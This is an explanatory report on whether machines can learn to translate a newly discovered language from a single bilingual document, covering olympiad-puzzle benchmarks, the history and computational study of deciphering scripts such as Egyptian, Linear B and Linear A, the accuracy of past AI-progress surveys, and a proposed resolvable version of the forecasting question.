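Linguistics olympiads, which are competitions for school students, set almost the same task as the survey question on a tiny scale. In a typical puzzle, contestants get a handful of sentences in an unfamiliar language with translations, and have to translate new ones. The four-sentence example above is a very easy puzzle of this kind. The setters make sure that the sentences contain enough information for contestants to solve the puzzle without already knowing any of the language.

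Researchers have turned these puzzles into tests for models. *UNVEILING* (2025) lists three collections: 96 puzzles in 81 languages from national competitions, 90 in 94 languages from the United Kingdom's olympiad, and 160 in 75 languages from the international olympiad. The variety makes it hard to prepare for a particular language. In the collection described in *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (2026), 186 languages appear in only one puzzle, 16 in two, and 3 in three.

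GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, got about 20 per cent of such answers exactly right, according to *True Zero-shot MT*. Later models did much better, but part of their success came from already knowing some of the languages. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) reports that o1, a model that OpenAI designed to reason at length before answering, did well mainly on puzzles about well-documented languages such as Italian, Japanese, Turkish and Finnish, and badly on languages with few resources, such as Wik-Mungkan, an Aboriginal language of Australia. A model that already knows Finnish can translate the Finnish sentences without solving the puzzle.

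Another 2025 benchmark, LingOly-TOO, partly solves this problem by systematically changing the spelling of the puzzle language, which makes the language hard to recognise but keeps the puzzle equally hard. Models did better on average with the original spelling, which is further evidence that they were drawing on earlier knowledge. The same method would work for longer bilingual documents.

Models released since o1 are much stronger at reasoning, so its failures in 2025 are weak evidence about what the leading systems of October 2026 can do. Solving puzzles would also be only part of the milestone. Puzzle writers choose sentences that lead to a clean solution, whereas a real document has irregular verbs, idioms, scribal errors and loose translations, and may not contain the necessary clues.

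### How close the tests come to the milestone

| Condition | Survey question | Kalamang test |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Newly discovered | Grammar, dictionary and test sentences all online |
| Difficulty | Difficult | No large relative, but Latin script and Indonesian loanwords |
| Material | One bilingual document | Grammar book, word list and extra translated sentences |
| Vocabulary | Every word in the document | 46% of Kalamang test words in the book, 72% with the extra material |
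| Text | A text | 50 separate short sentences in each direction |
| Direction | Into English | Both, but Google claimed equality only into Kalamang |
| Human standard | A team of experts | One beginner |

Most of these differences make the Kalamang test easier than the milestone. The missing vocabulary and the direction in which the models did best make it harder. The grammar book helps less than it seems to if Aycock and colleagues are right that models learn to translate from its examples. But linguists wrote the glosses, checked the translations and chose sentences to illustrate each feature of the language. Someone who found a bilingual contract or religious text would have none of that help.

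The milestone remains unproven mainly because nobody has published a comparison between a model and a team of experts. Experts in a team can check one another's guesses, and specialists in neighbouring languages may recognise related words. A team could also spend months on the document, while the Kalamang learner spent weeks and the Kanuri linguist translated 102 sentences alone.

How soon this milestone is reached probably depends on the length of the document. With a book-length bilingual text, a leading laboratory can use several methods that already work to some degree: putting the text in the prompt, training on its sentence pairs, and rewarding the model for good translations in other small languages. A system that combined them might well match a team of experts on plain narrative prose now. With only a page or two, the system would have to learn as much as the experts do from every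 word ending and repeated word, and then judge which questions the text leaves unresolved. Linguistics olympiad puzzles test the first skill, but published tests have hardly covered the second.

A fair test would be relatively inexpensive. Field linguists often return with translated recordings that they have not yet published. A single group could give one translated transcript to a model and to three or four linguists who do not know the language, then ask them all to translate a second, unseen text whose words all occur in the first. Fluent speakers would compare the English translations without knowing who produced them. The model would also have to translate the second text without the transcript, to show how much of the language it already knew.

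## Deciphering lost scripts

The survey question compares its bilingual document to the Rosetta Stone, which scholars began studying in 1799. They published the first secure readings 23 years later, with help from a related language and other inscriptions. Since 2010, researchers have written programs that match words in ancient languages with words in related ones, but the best results are on scripts that people had already deciphered. Most undeciphered scripts lack the evidence that both people and programs have relied on.

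### The Rosetta Stone

French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone in July 1799 near the Egyptian town it is named after. It carries a decree of 196 BC in three scripts: hieroglyphs, Demotic (a quicker script for writing Egyptian) and Greek. Scholars could read the Greek at once, but nobody had been able to read Egyptian writing for about 1,400 years. Only 14 lines of the hieroglyphs survive, all damaged. Most scholars also believed that hieroglyphs stood for ideas rather than sounds.

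Names helped scholars decipher Egyptian hieroglyphs because they sound much alike across languages. Egyptian scribes drew an oval ring, called a cartouche, around royal names. In the 1810s the English scientist Thomas Young proposed that the cartouche on the Rosetta Stone contained the name Ptolemy, and he assigned sounds to several of its signs. The French scholar Jean-François Champollion compared this cartouche with one on an obelisk from Philae, where a Greek inscription mentioned Cleopatra. The Egyptian spellings correspond roughly to "Ptolmys" and "Kliopatra". If the signs stood for sounds, the first, third and fourth signs of Ptolemy's name (p, o and l) should match the fifth, fourth and second signs of Cleopatra's, and they did. The signs for t differed, so Champollion concluded that two signs could share a sound.

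Both names were Greek, and Young thought that Egyptians spelled only foreign names by sound. In September 1822 Champollion examined copies of cartouches from much older temples. One contained a picture of the sun, an uncertain sign, and two signs for s. Champollion knew Coptic, the language of Egypt's Christians, which descends from ancient Egyptian and uses a mostly Greek alphabet. The Coptic word for "sun" is *re*, which suggested Ramesses, a pharaoh whose name Greek writers had recorded. The uncertain sign would then stand for a sound containing m. The same sign appears on the Rosetta Stone where the Greek text mentions a birthday, and the Coptic for "give birth" is *mise*, which also contains an m. Egyptians had therefore spelled their own words by sound too.

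Champollion presented his first results on Egyptian hieroglyphs in September 1822 and a fuller account in 1824. He died in 1832, and later scholars corrected parts of his system. Scholars needed decades more to read whole texts. In 1866 archaeologists found another decree in Greek and Egyptian, and scholars' reading of its hieroglyphs agreed with the Greek.

The survey question does not say how long the experts have or which related languages they know. Given a week and no knowledge of Coptic, Young and Champollion would probably have produced a few royal names, which a machine could easily match. With 23 years, Coptic and a supply of other inscriptions, they set a very high standard. In one respect Champollion's task was harder than the survey's, because most Egyptian words do not appear on the stone. A judge would have to set a time limit, perhaps six months, and let both the experts and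 the machine use everything published about other languages.

### Linear B and Linear A

The British architect Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, in 1952 without a bilingual text. The script has nearly 90 signs for sounds, too many for an alphabet and too few for a system with a sign for every word, so scholars guessed that most signs stood for syllables.

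In the 1940s Alice Kober of Brooklyn College found sets of words that began with the same signs and ended differently. If Latin were written in a syllabic script, *servi* and *servo* would end in different signs, *vi* and *vo*, which share a consonant. So signs that replace one another after the same stem probably start with the same consonant. Ventris extended the idea into a grid, putting signs that seemed to share a consonant in the same row and signs that seemed to share a vowel in the same column. He could fill in much of the grid without knowing any sounds, and one correct sound then gave the consonant for its whole row and the vowel for its whole column.

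Ventris guessed that some words found only on tablets from Crete were the names of Cretan towns. This gave him *ko-no-so* for Knossos and *a-mi-ni-so* for Amnisos, and other words then began to look like Greek, though he had expected a language related to Etruscan. In 1953 the archaeologist Carl Blegen tried the sound values on a newly cleaned tablet, and the word beside a drawing of a tripod came out as *ti-ri-po-de*. This was a fair test because Ventris had fixed the values before he knew of that tablet.

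Linear A is the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed. According to AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), the two share 60 core syllable signs, so scholars can guess how much of Linear A sounded, but its words do not clearly match those of any known language. Many of the texts are inventories, and arithmetic explains a little of them. The word *ku-ro*, for example, often precedes a number that is the sum of the numbers above it, so it very probably means "total".

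One reader of the linguistics blog Language Log therefore argued that Linear A is not really undeciphered, because it is the language that scholars don't understand. That makes Linear A a closer parallel to a newly discovered language than Egyptian hieroglyphs are, since the survey question is about translation, and a linguist recording a living language would already know its sounds.

### What makes a script readable

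Marc Zender, a linguist and anthropologist at Tulane University, lists five conditions for deciphering a script in Language Log's *Undeciphered writing systems* (2026). Scholars need to know the type of script, have enough of it, know or be able to reconstruct the language, understand the culture, and have a crucial clue, such as a bilingual inscription. The table covers three of these conditions for five ancient languages or scripts. Iberian is a language of ancient Spain.

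| Writing | Amount of text | Known relative | Text in two languages | Can scholars read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | Very large | Coptic | Yes | Yes |
| Ugaritic | About 7,400 different words | Hebrew | Not needed | Yes |
| Linear B | Thousands of tablets | Greek | None | Yes |
| Iberian | About 3,500 stretches of text | None agreed | Short coin legends | Sounds only |
| Linear A | About 7,500 signs | None agreed | None | Many sounds, little meaning |

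A related language can make up for the lack of a bilingual text, as Greek did when Ventris deciphered Linear B. If no related language is known, a few bilingual fragments may reveal the sounds and little else, as with Iberian.

A formula that the mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1949 for secret codes helps to explain why the language matters so much. The length of message needed to identify the right solution is about

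n = log₂(K) / D

where K is the number of possible keys and D measures, in bits per sign, how strongly the patterns of the language rule out wrong solutions. A script with 60 signs for 60 known syllables has 60! possible keys, and log₂(60!) is about 272 bits. If D were 2 bits, some 136 signs would be enough. With 7,500 signs, Linear A would have more than fifty times that amount.

Nobody can calculate D without knowing the language. Someone deciphering an unknown language also has to choose its vocabulary and grammar, and every free choice multiplies K.

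In Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear A* (2023), Elizabeth Barber applies her 1974 method for estimating how much text a decipherment needs. She concludes that there is too little Linear A text to prove a decipherment if the language is unrelated to any that scholars know, or if it resembles Semitic languages such as Hebrew and Arabic. In Semitic languages, a word's consonants carry its basic meaning and its vowels carry much of its grammar, but each Linear A sign combines a consonant with a vowel. If the language belongs to another familiar family, she thinks there is barely enough text. Without enough text, she writes, no one can prove or disprove a proposed reading.

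### Programs that match related languages

Ugaritic was the first lost language on which a decipherment program did well. Archaeologists found clay tablets written in it in Syria in 1929, and the French scholar Charles Virolleaud saw that they used only thirty signs, which suggested an alphabet. Hans Bauer, a German scholar of Semitic languages, identified two letters by looking for signs that behaved like Hebrew prefixes and suffixes. He also guessed correctly that a word on an axe meant "axe", but he got its sounds wrong. Édouard Dhorme corrected them, and by 1932 scholars could read the language.

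Snyder, Barzilay and Knight (2010), in *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment*, built a program on the same reasoning. They illustrate it with three English words written with digits for letters: 15234, 1525 and 4352. The endings -34 and -5 both follow 152-, so they might be the English endings -ed and -s. If so, 4352 is "des" plus an unknown letter, probably "desk", which makes 2 a k. Then 152 ends in "sk" and must be "ask".

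The program divided each Ugaritic word into a prefix, a stem and a suffix, and looked for a Hebrew counterpart to each. It gave a pair of stems a probability proportional to

(c + α × q) / (n + α)

Here c is the number of other words to which the program has already assigned that pair, n is the number of other words, q is the probability of the pair judging by letter correspondences alone, and α is a constant. Repetition makes frequent pairs more probable, while rare pairs depend on letter correspondences. The program repeatedly guessed pairs and recalculated the probabilities. It also favoured solutions in which each letter corresponded to only one or two letters of the other alphabet. Without that preference, its accuracy fell from 60 to 46 per cent.

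The program matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters correctly and found the right Hebrew word for 60.4 per cent of the Ugaritic words that have a Hebrew relative, or cognate. An older method for solving codes matched 22 letters and found 29 per cent of the words. But only 2,155 of the collection's 7,386 words had an identified cognate, so the program found the right Hebrew word for about 18 per cent of the vocabulary. It matched single words and did not translate sentences. The researchers also gave the program the information that Hebrew was related, where each word ended, and which prefixes and suffixes Hebrew uses.

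Andrew Robinson, who writes about undeciphered scripts, objected that the method needs clear divisions between words and an alphabet that corresponds to a known one. He thought the important undeciphered scripts almost certainly lacked such an alphabet. Mind Matters (2019) quotes his email from MIT's news service.

Linear B partly answers that objection, because its signs stand for syllables. Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, trained a neural network to rewrite words of the lost language, sign by sign, in the known one. A second procedure then paired the rewritten words one to one with words from the known language, to minimize the total number of spelling changes. Suppose the network rewrites two Linear B words as "konoso" and "aminiso", and the Greek list contains "knosos" and "amnisos". The correct pairing needs four changes in total, and the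 reverse pairing needs nine. The network then trained on these pairs, and the cycle repeated.

The method raised the Ugaritic score to 65.9 per cent. For Linear B, it correctly paired 84.7 per cent of 919 words with their Greek equivalents. In a harder test, which used only 455 Greek names and left about half the Linear B words without a partner, it found 67.3 per cent of the pairs.

These are good scores for an automatic method, but they do not show that the program could have done Ventris's work. The word pairs came from a dictionary that scholars compiled after he had deciphered the script, and the researchers removed uncertain translations. In the easier test, every Greek word on the list matched a word in the script. Ventris had no such list, and for years he did not think the language was Greek. Much of the program's success also came from rules its designers supplied. When they removed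 the rule that letters keep the same order in related words, accuracy on Ugaritic fell to zero.

### Unknown relatives and undivided text

In *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*, Luo, Hartmann and colleagues (2020) dropped two of the convenient assumptions. Their program receives text without reliable word divisions and has to find stretches that resemble words in a known language. It also takes into account that some sound changes are more likely than others. For example, b and p are both made with the lips, so one can easily turn into the other, whereas k rarely becomes m.

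They tested it on Gothic, an extinct Germanic language that scholars can read. The table shows how often the correct known word was among the program's ten best guesses when the text had no word divisions.

| Known language | Program knows no Gothic sounds | Program knows all Gothic sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-Germanic | 82.0% | 86.3% |
| Old Norse | 21.3% | 59.7% |
| Old English | 4.6% | 49.7% |

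The first row is less impressive than it looks. Proto-Germanic, the ancestor of the Germanic languages, left no texts. Linguists reconstructed its words by comparing its descendants, and Gothic was among their most important sources, so the word list already contained some of what the program was supposed to find. Old Norse and Old English are a better test because they are recorded languages, and the results with them are poor when no sounds are known.

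The researchers then tried the program on Iberian, a language nobody understands. A bronze tablet recording a grant of Roman citizenship to Iberian soldiers had helped scholars identify Iberian personal names in Latin spelling. The program had the right name element, out of 64, among its ten best guesses 60 per cent of the time, or 75 per cent when it was given the sounds. Random guessing would score about 16 per cent. The program could therefore find Iberian names, but this did not test translation, because names do not need translating.

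The researchers also used the program to look for related languages by measuring how much of a text it could match with each known language, and how confidently. It picked the right relatives for Gothic and Ugaritic. For Iberian, no language clearly stood out, although Basque did slightly better than the others. Most scholars also doubt that Iberian has a living relative. Such a test could save scholars from pursuing a false relative, but without a relative or a bilingual text, the program has no way to learn what the words mean.

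### Claims that AI has read a script

In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer and amateur linguist, claimed to have deciphered Linear A. AI Clambake's article, by someone who knows him socially, reports that he identified the language as an extinct Semitic one related to Hebrew. He started from a prayer that occurs in several versions and read sign 301, whose sound is unknown, as "na". This made one word a form of a Semitic root meaning "to dwell". He then proposed sounds for 40 signs and meanings for 408 words. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software that searched the inscriptions.

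The headline credited an AI engineer but could be misread as crediting the AI. In an online discussion reproduced by Frontpage, the article's author wrote that Claude "did NOT crack the code" and had played a supporting role. In Mint's *Cracking the code*, Jane Adkins of Dublin City University also describes the idea as the engineer's and the software as a research assistant. She argues that patterns cannot reveal meanings without a known related language or a bilingual text.

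A weakness in Di Mino's reading is that scholars already have a sign for "na", which appears four times in the version of the prayer printed by AI Clambake. A scribe might use two signs for slightly different sounds, but Di Mino would need to show that this scribe did.

The larger problem is that words can match by chance. Biblical Hebrew has roughly 2,000 roots, most of them with three consonants, and its 22 letters allow 10,648 three-letter combinations, so a random combination has about a 19 per cent chance of being a root. Linear B writes l and r with the same signs, and Linear A may merge consonants too. If each consonant in a three-consonant word could stand for either of two Hebrew ones, the word has eight possible spellings, and the chance that at least one is a root is 1 − 0.81⁸, or about 80 per cent. This figure is rough because real roots are not spread evenly, but a long list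 of Semitic-looking words is weak evidence on its own. According to the article, Di Mino ran simulations to check whether his matches were due to luck, but the simulations would need to account for this flexibility in matching.

Specialists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the work in June, and Adkins still described it as under review. Barber's 2023 argument predates the claim but applies to it. If she is right, reviewers could find mistakes in Di Mino's method, but the surviving inscriptions could not show whether a Semitic reading is correct. New inscriptions that made sense when read with his sign values would be much better evidence.

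Woods and Jemelka make a more modest claim in *Linear A*. They use Claude Code, ChatGPT and Codex to search and compare the inscriptions, but say that the grammar, vocabulary and language family remain unresolved. They concentrate on the accounts, where totals and quantities can show that a reading is wrong.

Other reports of AI "deciphering" ancient writing concern languages that people already know. Language Log's *Archive for Decipherment* collects several from 2025, including a tool that predicts missing words in damaged Latin inscriptions and the reading of a charred Greek scroll from Herculaneum. These results are useful, but scholars can check them against a language they understand. The archive also covers Linear Elamite, a script from ancient Iran, but recent progress on it is mainly the work of the French archaeologist François Desset.

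Schneier on Security's *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher* (2026) discusses a report that Anthropic's model solved an old cipher, though one reader there questioned the sourcing. Even if the report is right, solving a cipher is weak evidence that a model could decipher Linear A, because a cipher usually conceals a message in a known language.

### Forecasts for unread scripts

Forecasts about unread scripts tend to lack dates. Snyder and colleagues cite Robinson's 2002 claim that successful decipherment had required "a synthesis of logic and intuition" that computers presumably could not possess. No program has yet read an unread script, but his claim, like Bar-Hillel's "never", goes further than his evidence. Programs now reproduce some of the reasoning he had in mind. A more optimistic Language Log article from 2026 suggests that better AI may make up for one or more of Zender's missing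 conditions, without saying which or when. A reader replied that he could not see how AI would do this.

Better software could help to classify a script or compare it with hundreds of possible relatives, but it cannot produce more Minoan tablets. A forecast of when Linear A will be deciphered is therefore partly a forecast about archaeology. If excavators found a long bilingual inscription next year, people might make rapid progress with or without AI. A forecaster could give one probability assuming only the present collection of texts and another assuming a bilingual is found. A fair resolution criterion would require a published set of sound values and word meanings to make sense of inscriptions found afterwards, as Ventris's values did with the tripod tablet.

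## How accurate the forecasts have been and why the dates are hard to fix

In 2016, AI researchers predicted that some milestones would come sooner than they did, and about as many later. In 2022, they predicted nearly all of them too late. Forecasts of AI test scores and revenue have also been both too high and too low. Progress is hard to predict, but much of the difficulty with translation comes from questions that don't specify what would count as success.

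### Grading the 2016 and 2022 surveys

Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared the median forecasts for 32 milestones with what machines had achieved by June 2023. For the 2016 survey, he counts six milestones that came earlier than forecast and six that came later or were overdue. Only one fell outside the respondents' 90 per cent range. They had been 90 per cent sure that a machine would have beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, and none had.

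The 2022 respondents forecast the same tasks much less accurately. Nine milestones came early and none came late or on time. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10 per cent chance of happening by the time they did.

Most of the nine errors came from one product that respondents did not foresee, and from earlier results that they had missed or did not think were good enough. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, and the judges in Alexander's exercise decided that it met five milestones that the median respondent had expected to take between four and ten years. Machines had met at least three others before the survey began. For instance, a program called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 still expected this in 2027.

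Respondents also ranked the tasks badly. The correlation between when they expected a machine to do each task and when one did was 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. Alexander takes this as a sign that the forecasts contained a little information, but that is doubtful, because 32 pairs of unrelated numbers typically have a correlation about 0.18 (1/√31) away from zero.

Alexander calls the grading "hard and subjective", and his figures show why. If a miss of half a year counts, his table for 2016 has six early milestones and eight late or overdue ones. The same table has machines making a 3D model from a video in 2021 and transcribing accented speech in 2022, but his table for 2022 marks both as unmet.

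Different graders disagree more sharply. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, judged that machines had reached two of the 2016 milestones by the start of 2022, one for Atari games and one for poker. Alexander's table for 2016 lists four as met by then: poker, sorting unfamiliar images into classes, making a 3D model from a video, and writing simple Python programs. Only poker is on both lists, and Alexander marks the Atari milestone as still unmet in 2023.

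How accurate the 2016 forecasts look depends on who counts the milestones. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the 2016 answers implied 3.92 milestones would be achieved by January 2022, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 to 7. They counted two, which makes the respondents slightly too optimistic, though the difference is within the range of chance. Alexander counted four, which would make the forecast almost exact.

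In June 2023, Alexander marked all three translation milestones as unmet. Evidence published since then suggests that machines matched a fluent amateur between late 2023 and 2025. If so, the 2016 forecast of 2023 or 2024 was about right, and the 2022 forecast of 2027 was two to four years too late.

### Do people forecast a date or a distance?

Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Whenever the question is asked, "about six years" implies that the problem is hard but that people are making progress on it. If AI first performs the task in 2023, that answer looks prescient from someone who gave it in 2016 and foolish from someone who gave it in 2022. A well-known version of this idea is Platt's Law, Charles Platt's observation that forecasts always put transformative AI about 30 years away.

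Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast dates for the 32 milestones moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved by six years if respondents had still expected each milestone to be the same number of years away.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new group of researchers and also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Ten people answered the question about the fluent amateur both times.

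| Milestone and respondents | Earlier 50% date | Later 50% date | Shift in years | Shift if waits stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent amateur, 2016 and 2022 surveys | 2023 | 2027 | +4 | +6 |
| Subtitled films, 2016 and 2022 surveys | 2026 | 2028 | +2 | +6 |
| Single document, 2016 and 2022 surveys | 2036 | 2032 | −4 | +6 |
| Fluent amateur, 2016 sample and new 2019 sample | 2024.4 | 2025.5 | +1.1 | +3.4 |
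| Fluent amateur, same ten people in 2016 and 2019 | 2023.3 | 2029.6 | +6.3 | +3.4 |

Alexander's explanation fits the forecasts for the fluent-amateur milestone fairly well between 2016 and 2022, and those for subtitled films less well. It does not fit the single-document milestone, whose forecast date moved closer, or the ten people who answered twice, whose expected wait grew. Among the nine of them who had named years directly, the median wait rose from 5 years to 10.

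Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Zhang and colleagues also changed the question. In 2016 respondents predicted when a task would be feasible, while in 2019 they predicted when somebody would have achieved it and made the result public. A later date in 2019 may therefore mean only that people expected a delay between feasibility and a public result. An earlier date would have been better evidence that they had changed their minds, since the 2019 standard is harder to meet.

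Their tables also show that Alexander's 2023 date for the fluent amateur is the median answer of the 26 people in 2016 who named a year directly. The other 16 gave probabilities for fixed years, and their median was a 50 per cent chance within ten years, or by 2026. Asking similar people the same question in two forms at the same time therefore produced dates three years apart, which is not much less than a four-year shift between surveys.

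### Forecasts of scores and revenue

Some recent forecasts are easier to grade because they are about published numbers. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025, collected in a survey by the publication AI Digest. The survey had no questions about translation.

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
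| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, where 1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
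| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Forecasters underestimated Cybench scores and revenue, and overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern. Some of their written arguments were sensible but led to wrong forecasts. Many thought AI companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because those would attract scrutiny. Some expected companies to train models specifically for SWE-bench Verified, so they guessed too high.

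The revenue forecast started from an outdated figure, but that explains only part of the error. Epoch AI puts the true starting point at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters used growth rates of up to threefold, which would have given $19.2 billion from that base, but revenue grew almost fivefold. The forecasters were unusually bullish about AI, with half expecting machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so scepticism does not explain their low forecast.

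Panels with broader membership have mostly underestimated test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

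A reader commenting on the programming result points out that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14 per cent would solve at least five of 15 about one time in 20, and companies release many models. The experts' forecast was wrong, since the question was about the best published score, but the score exaggerates how badly they misjudged what models could do.

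Forecasting websites have beaten simple baselines on AI, but by less than on other subjects. Alexander cites Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a site that scores volunteers' forecasts. Grilo compared the crowd's forecasts with those of a formula that estimates an event's chance from how often it has happened before. The crowd's advantage was 1.25 points on all questions but 0.88 on the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to forecast, or the site may have asked harder questions about it.

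### Tasks that no laboratory attempts

Dostert in 1954 and Kurzweil in the 1990s were too optimistic about machine translation, while Bar-Hillel and the 2022 respondents were too pessimistic. Some of the likely causes of these errors make a forecast hard to grade, and others make its date wrong.

Nobody can observe whether a task is feasible, in the AI Impacts sense, unless a laboratory attempts it. Zhang and colleagues discuss Angry Birds as an example. University teams with little computing power have won most of the annual competitions, so machines might still lose to people only because no large company has tried. The competition's organisers suspect instead that current methods are poorly suited to the game. Nobody knows which explanation is right, so it is unclear whether Alexander was right to grade the Angry Birds forecast, the best-known failure in his grading, as wrong.

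The same doubt applies to the subtitled films and the single document, though hardly to the fluent amateur. The rule that Zhang and colleagues used, under which somebody must achieve the task publicly, removes the uncertainty but changes the forecast:

P(achieved publicly) = P(feasible) × P(someone does it and publishes | feasible)

Suppose a respondent thinks the single-document task has an 80 per cent chance of being feasible by 2033 and, if it is feasible, a 25 per cent chance of having been demonstrated by then. The respondent should answer 80 per cent to the original question, about feasibility, and 20 per cent to the stricter one, about demonstration. The second answer is easier to grade but depends mostly on what laboratories find interesting.

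### Which people the machine has to match

If a milestone doesn't specify which human translators the machine must match, its date can vary by years even if everyone agrees about how good the machine is. Suppose the quality of amateurs' translations has a standard deviation of 6 points on some scale, and machines improve by 3 points a year. A machine would then pass the median amateur about 16 months before it passed one better than three-quarters of amateurs (0.67 × 6 / 3 = 1.3 years). It would take more than two and a half years to get from the median to the top tenth.

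The actual range of dates for Chinese has been wider. A grader could choose any date from 2018, when crowd workers could not distinguish Microsoft's system from human translators, to 2025, when professional judges scored the best machine system above an agency's translators.

This explains why the date for matching a fluent amateur is a range. It explains the 2022 error less well, because 2027 is too late by almost any standard lower than matching a good professional in every language.

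### Questions with several meanings

The question about subtitled films is the clearest case of ambiguous wording, because its grade depends on whether the subtitles are in English, which makes the task easier, or in the new language.

Ambiguity also makes the combined forecast less accurate. Suppose half the respondents have the easier task in mind and give it an even chance within 5 years, while the other half have the harder one in mind and give it an even chance within 20. With the simplest curve from the earlier survey examples, the average reaches 50 per cent after 9.3 years. That is a poor forecast for both tasks, and even respondents who judged their own version perfectly would appear to be wrong. The actual 2016 answer was 10 years, though nobody knows how respondents read the question.

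To catch such problems, the researchers asked test respondents to say aloud what they thought the questions meant as they answered, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This works well when a question confuses people, but it can miss an ambiguity if each person finds the meaning obvious or if the few people in the test happen to interpret the question the same way.

Summaries make the dates even harder to fix because they can leave out conditions. Alexander's label for the single-document milestone is "Decode an unknown language using a Rosetta Stone like artifact". It omits the comparison with a team of experts, the translation into English and the guarantee that every word of the text appears in the document. Someone grading from the label might count the milestone as met by a machine that worked out only a few dozen words.

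Careful forecasters can also misstate their own results. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23 per cent. Its report first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

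### Skills that arrive with general models

General models have reached milestones in translation, though forecasters often picture a system built for the task. By late 2023, GPT-4 translated about as well as junior professionals, and in 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won the main translation competition. This skill was partly planned, since developers trained such models on some translation examples. The ability to use a Kalamang grammar was much less planned. It became possible largely because Google built a model that could accept very long prompts, which are useful for many other purposes.

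When a general model improves, many tasks can become feasible together. The 2022 survey fits this pattern, since one product met five milestones at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another jump, in which models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as they grew. It also notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

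This is probably the best explanation for why the 2022 respondents gave such a late date for machines matching a fluent amateur. They could see good specialised translation systems but could not have known how quickly chatbots would improve. The 2016 respondents also seem to have been partly lucky, because they were right about when machines would match an amateur, but very few of them could have foreseen how it would happen.

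The explanation has limits, because a general model still needs data to learn from. In the 2025 competition, the best systems were largely unusable in Maasai despite the progress in general models. A forecaster who had learned only that general models arrive sooner than people expect would have been wrong about Maasai.

### Chosen examples

Demonstrations mislead forecasters when the people giving them choose the material, because machines then look closer to human translators than they are. The 1954 demonstration used sentences its makers had fitted to their rules, and it led to Dostert's forecast of three to five years. Microsoft's 2018 test included many sentences that translators had already simplified. Google's announcement that its model matched a human learner of Kalamang covered only the translation direction in which the model did best.

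Sceptics also select their examples. Bar-Hillel picked "The box was in the pen" because the programs he knew could not handle it, then drew a conclusion about every possible program. This was more honest than a prepared demonstration, because he explained exactly why he had chosen the sentence. But one hard sentence is no better than sixty easy ones for predicting when machine translation will reach a milestone.

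Testing systems on unseen material chosen by someone else corrects for both habits. The annual translation competitions do this, and they have been a much better guide to progress than announcements or counterexamples. No such competition exists for learning a language from films or from one document.

### Rewriting the single-document question

The question about the newly discovered language has nearly all of these problems. The following version is one way to specify the missing conditions so that the question can be resolved.

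| Condition | Grace and colleagues | Rewritten question |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Newly discovered and difficult | One with no published grammar, dictionary or texts and no widely spoken close relative; a panel of field linguists keeps its name secret until the test |
| Bilingual document | One, of any length | 1,000 sentences from recorded stories, with English translations and no notes on grammar |
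| Vocabulary | Every word is in the document | Every dictionary word is in the document, but not necessarily every form of it |
| Text to translate | A text | 400 unpublished sentences from other stories |
| Human standard | A team of experts | Three linguists who have each written a grammar and do not know the language or its relatives |
| Time and help | No limit | 20 working days for the team, with reference books but no AI; 20 days for the machine, with no human help |
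| Success | As well as the team | A score of at least 50 out of 100 |
| Deadline | The respondent names a date | One test a year, each with a new language, from 2027 to 2033 |

Three fluent speakers of the language who also know English would compare the two translations of each sentence, without knowing which came from the machine. The machine gets one point for each sentence on which most judges prefer its translation and half a point for each tie. If W is the number of wins and T the number of ties, the score is

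S = 100 × (W + T/2) / 400

A machine with 150 wins, 90 ties and 160 losses would score 48.75 and narrowly fail.

The organisers would run the best publicly available models themselves and also accept entries from laboratories, so that the test would not depend on whether a company was interested. They would also have each model translate the sentences without the document. If the judges found more than 5 per cent of those translations correct, the organisers would replace the language with a reserve, because the model might already know it.

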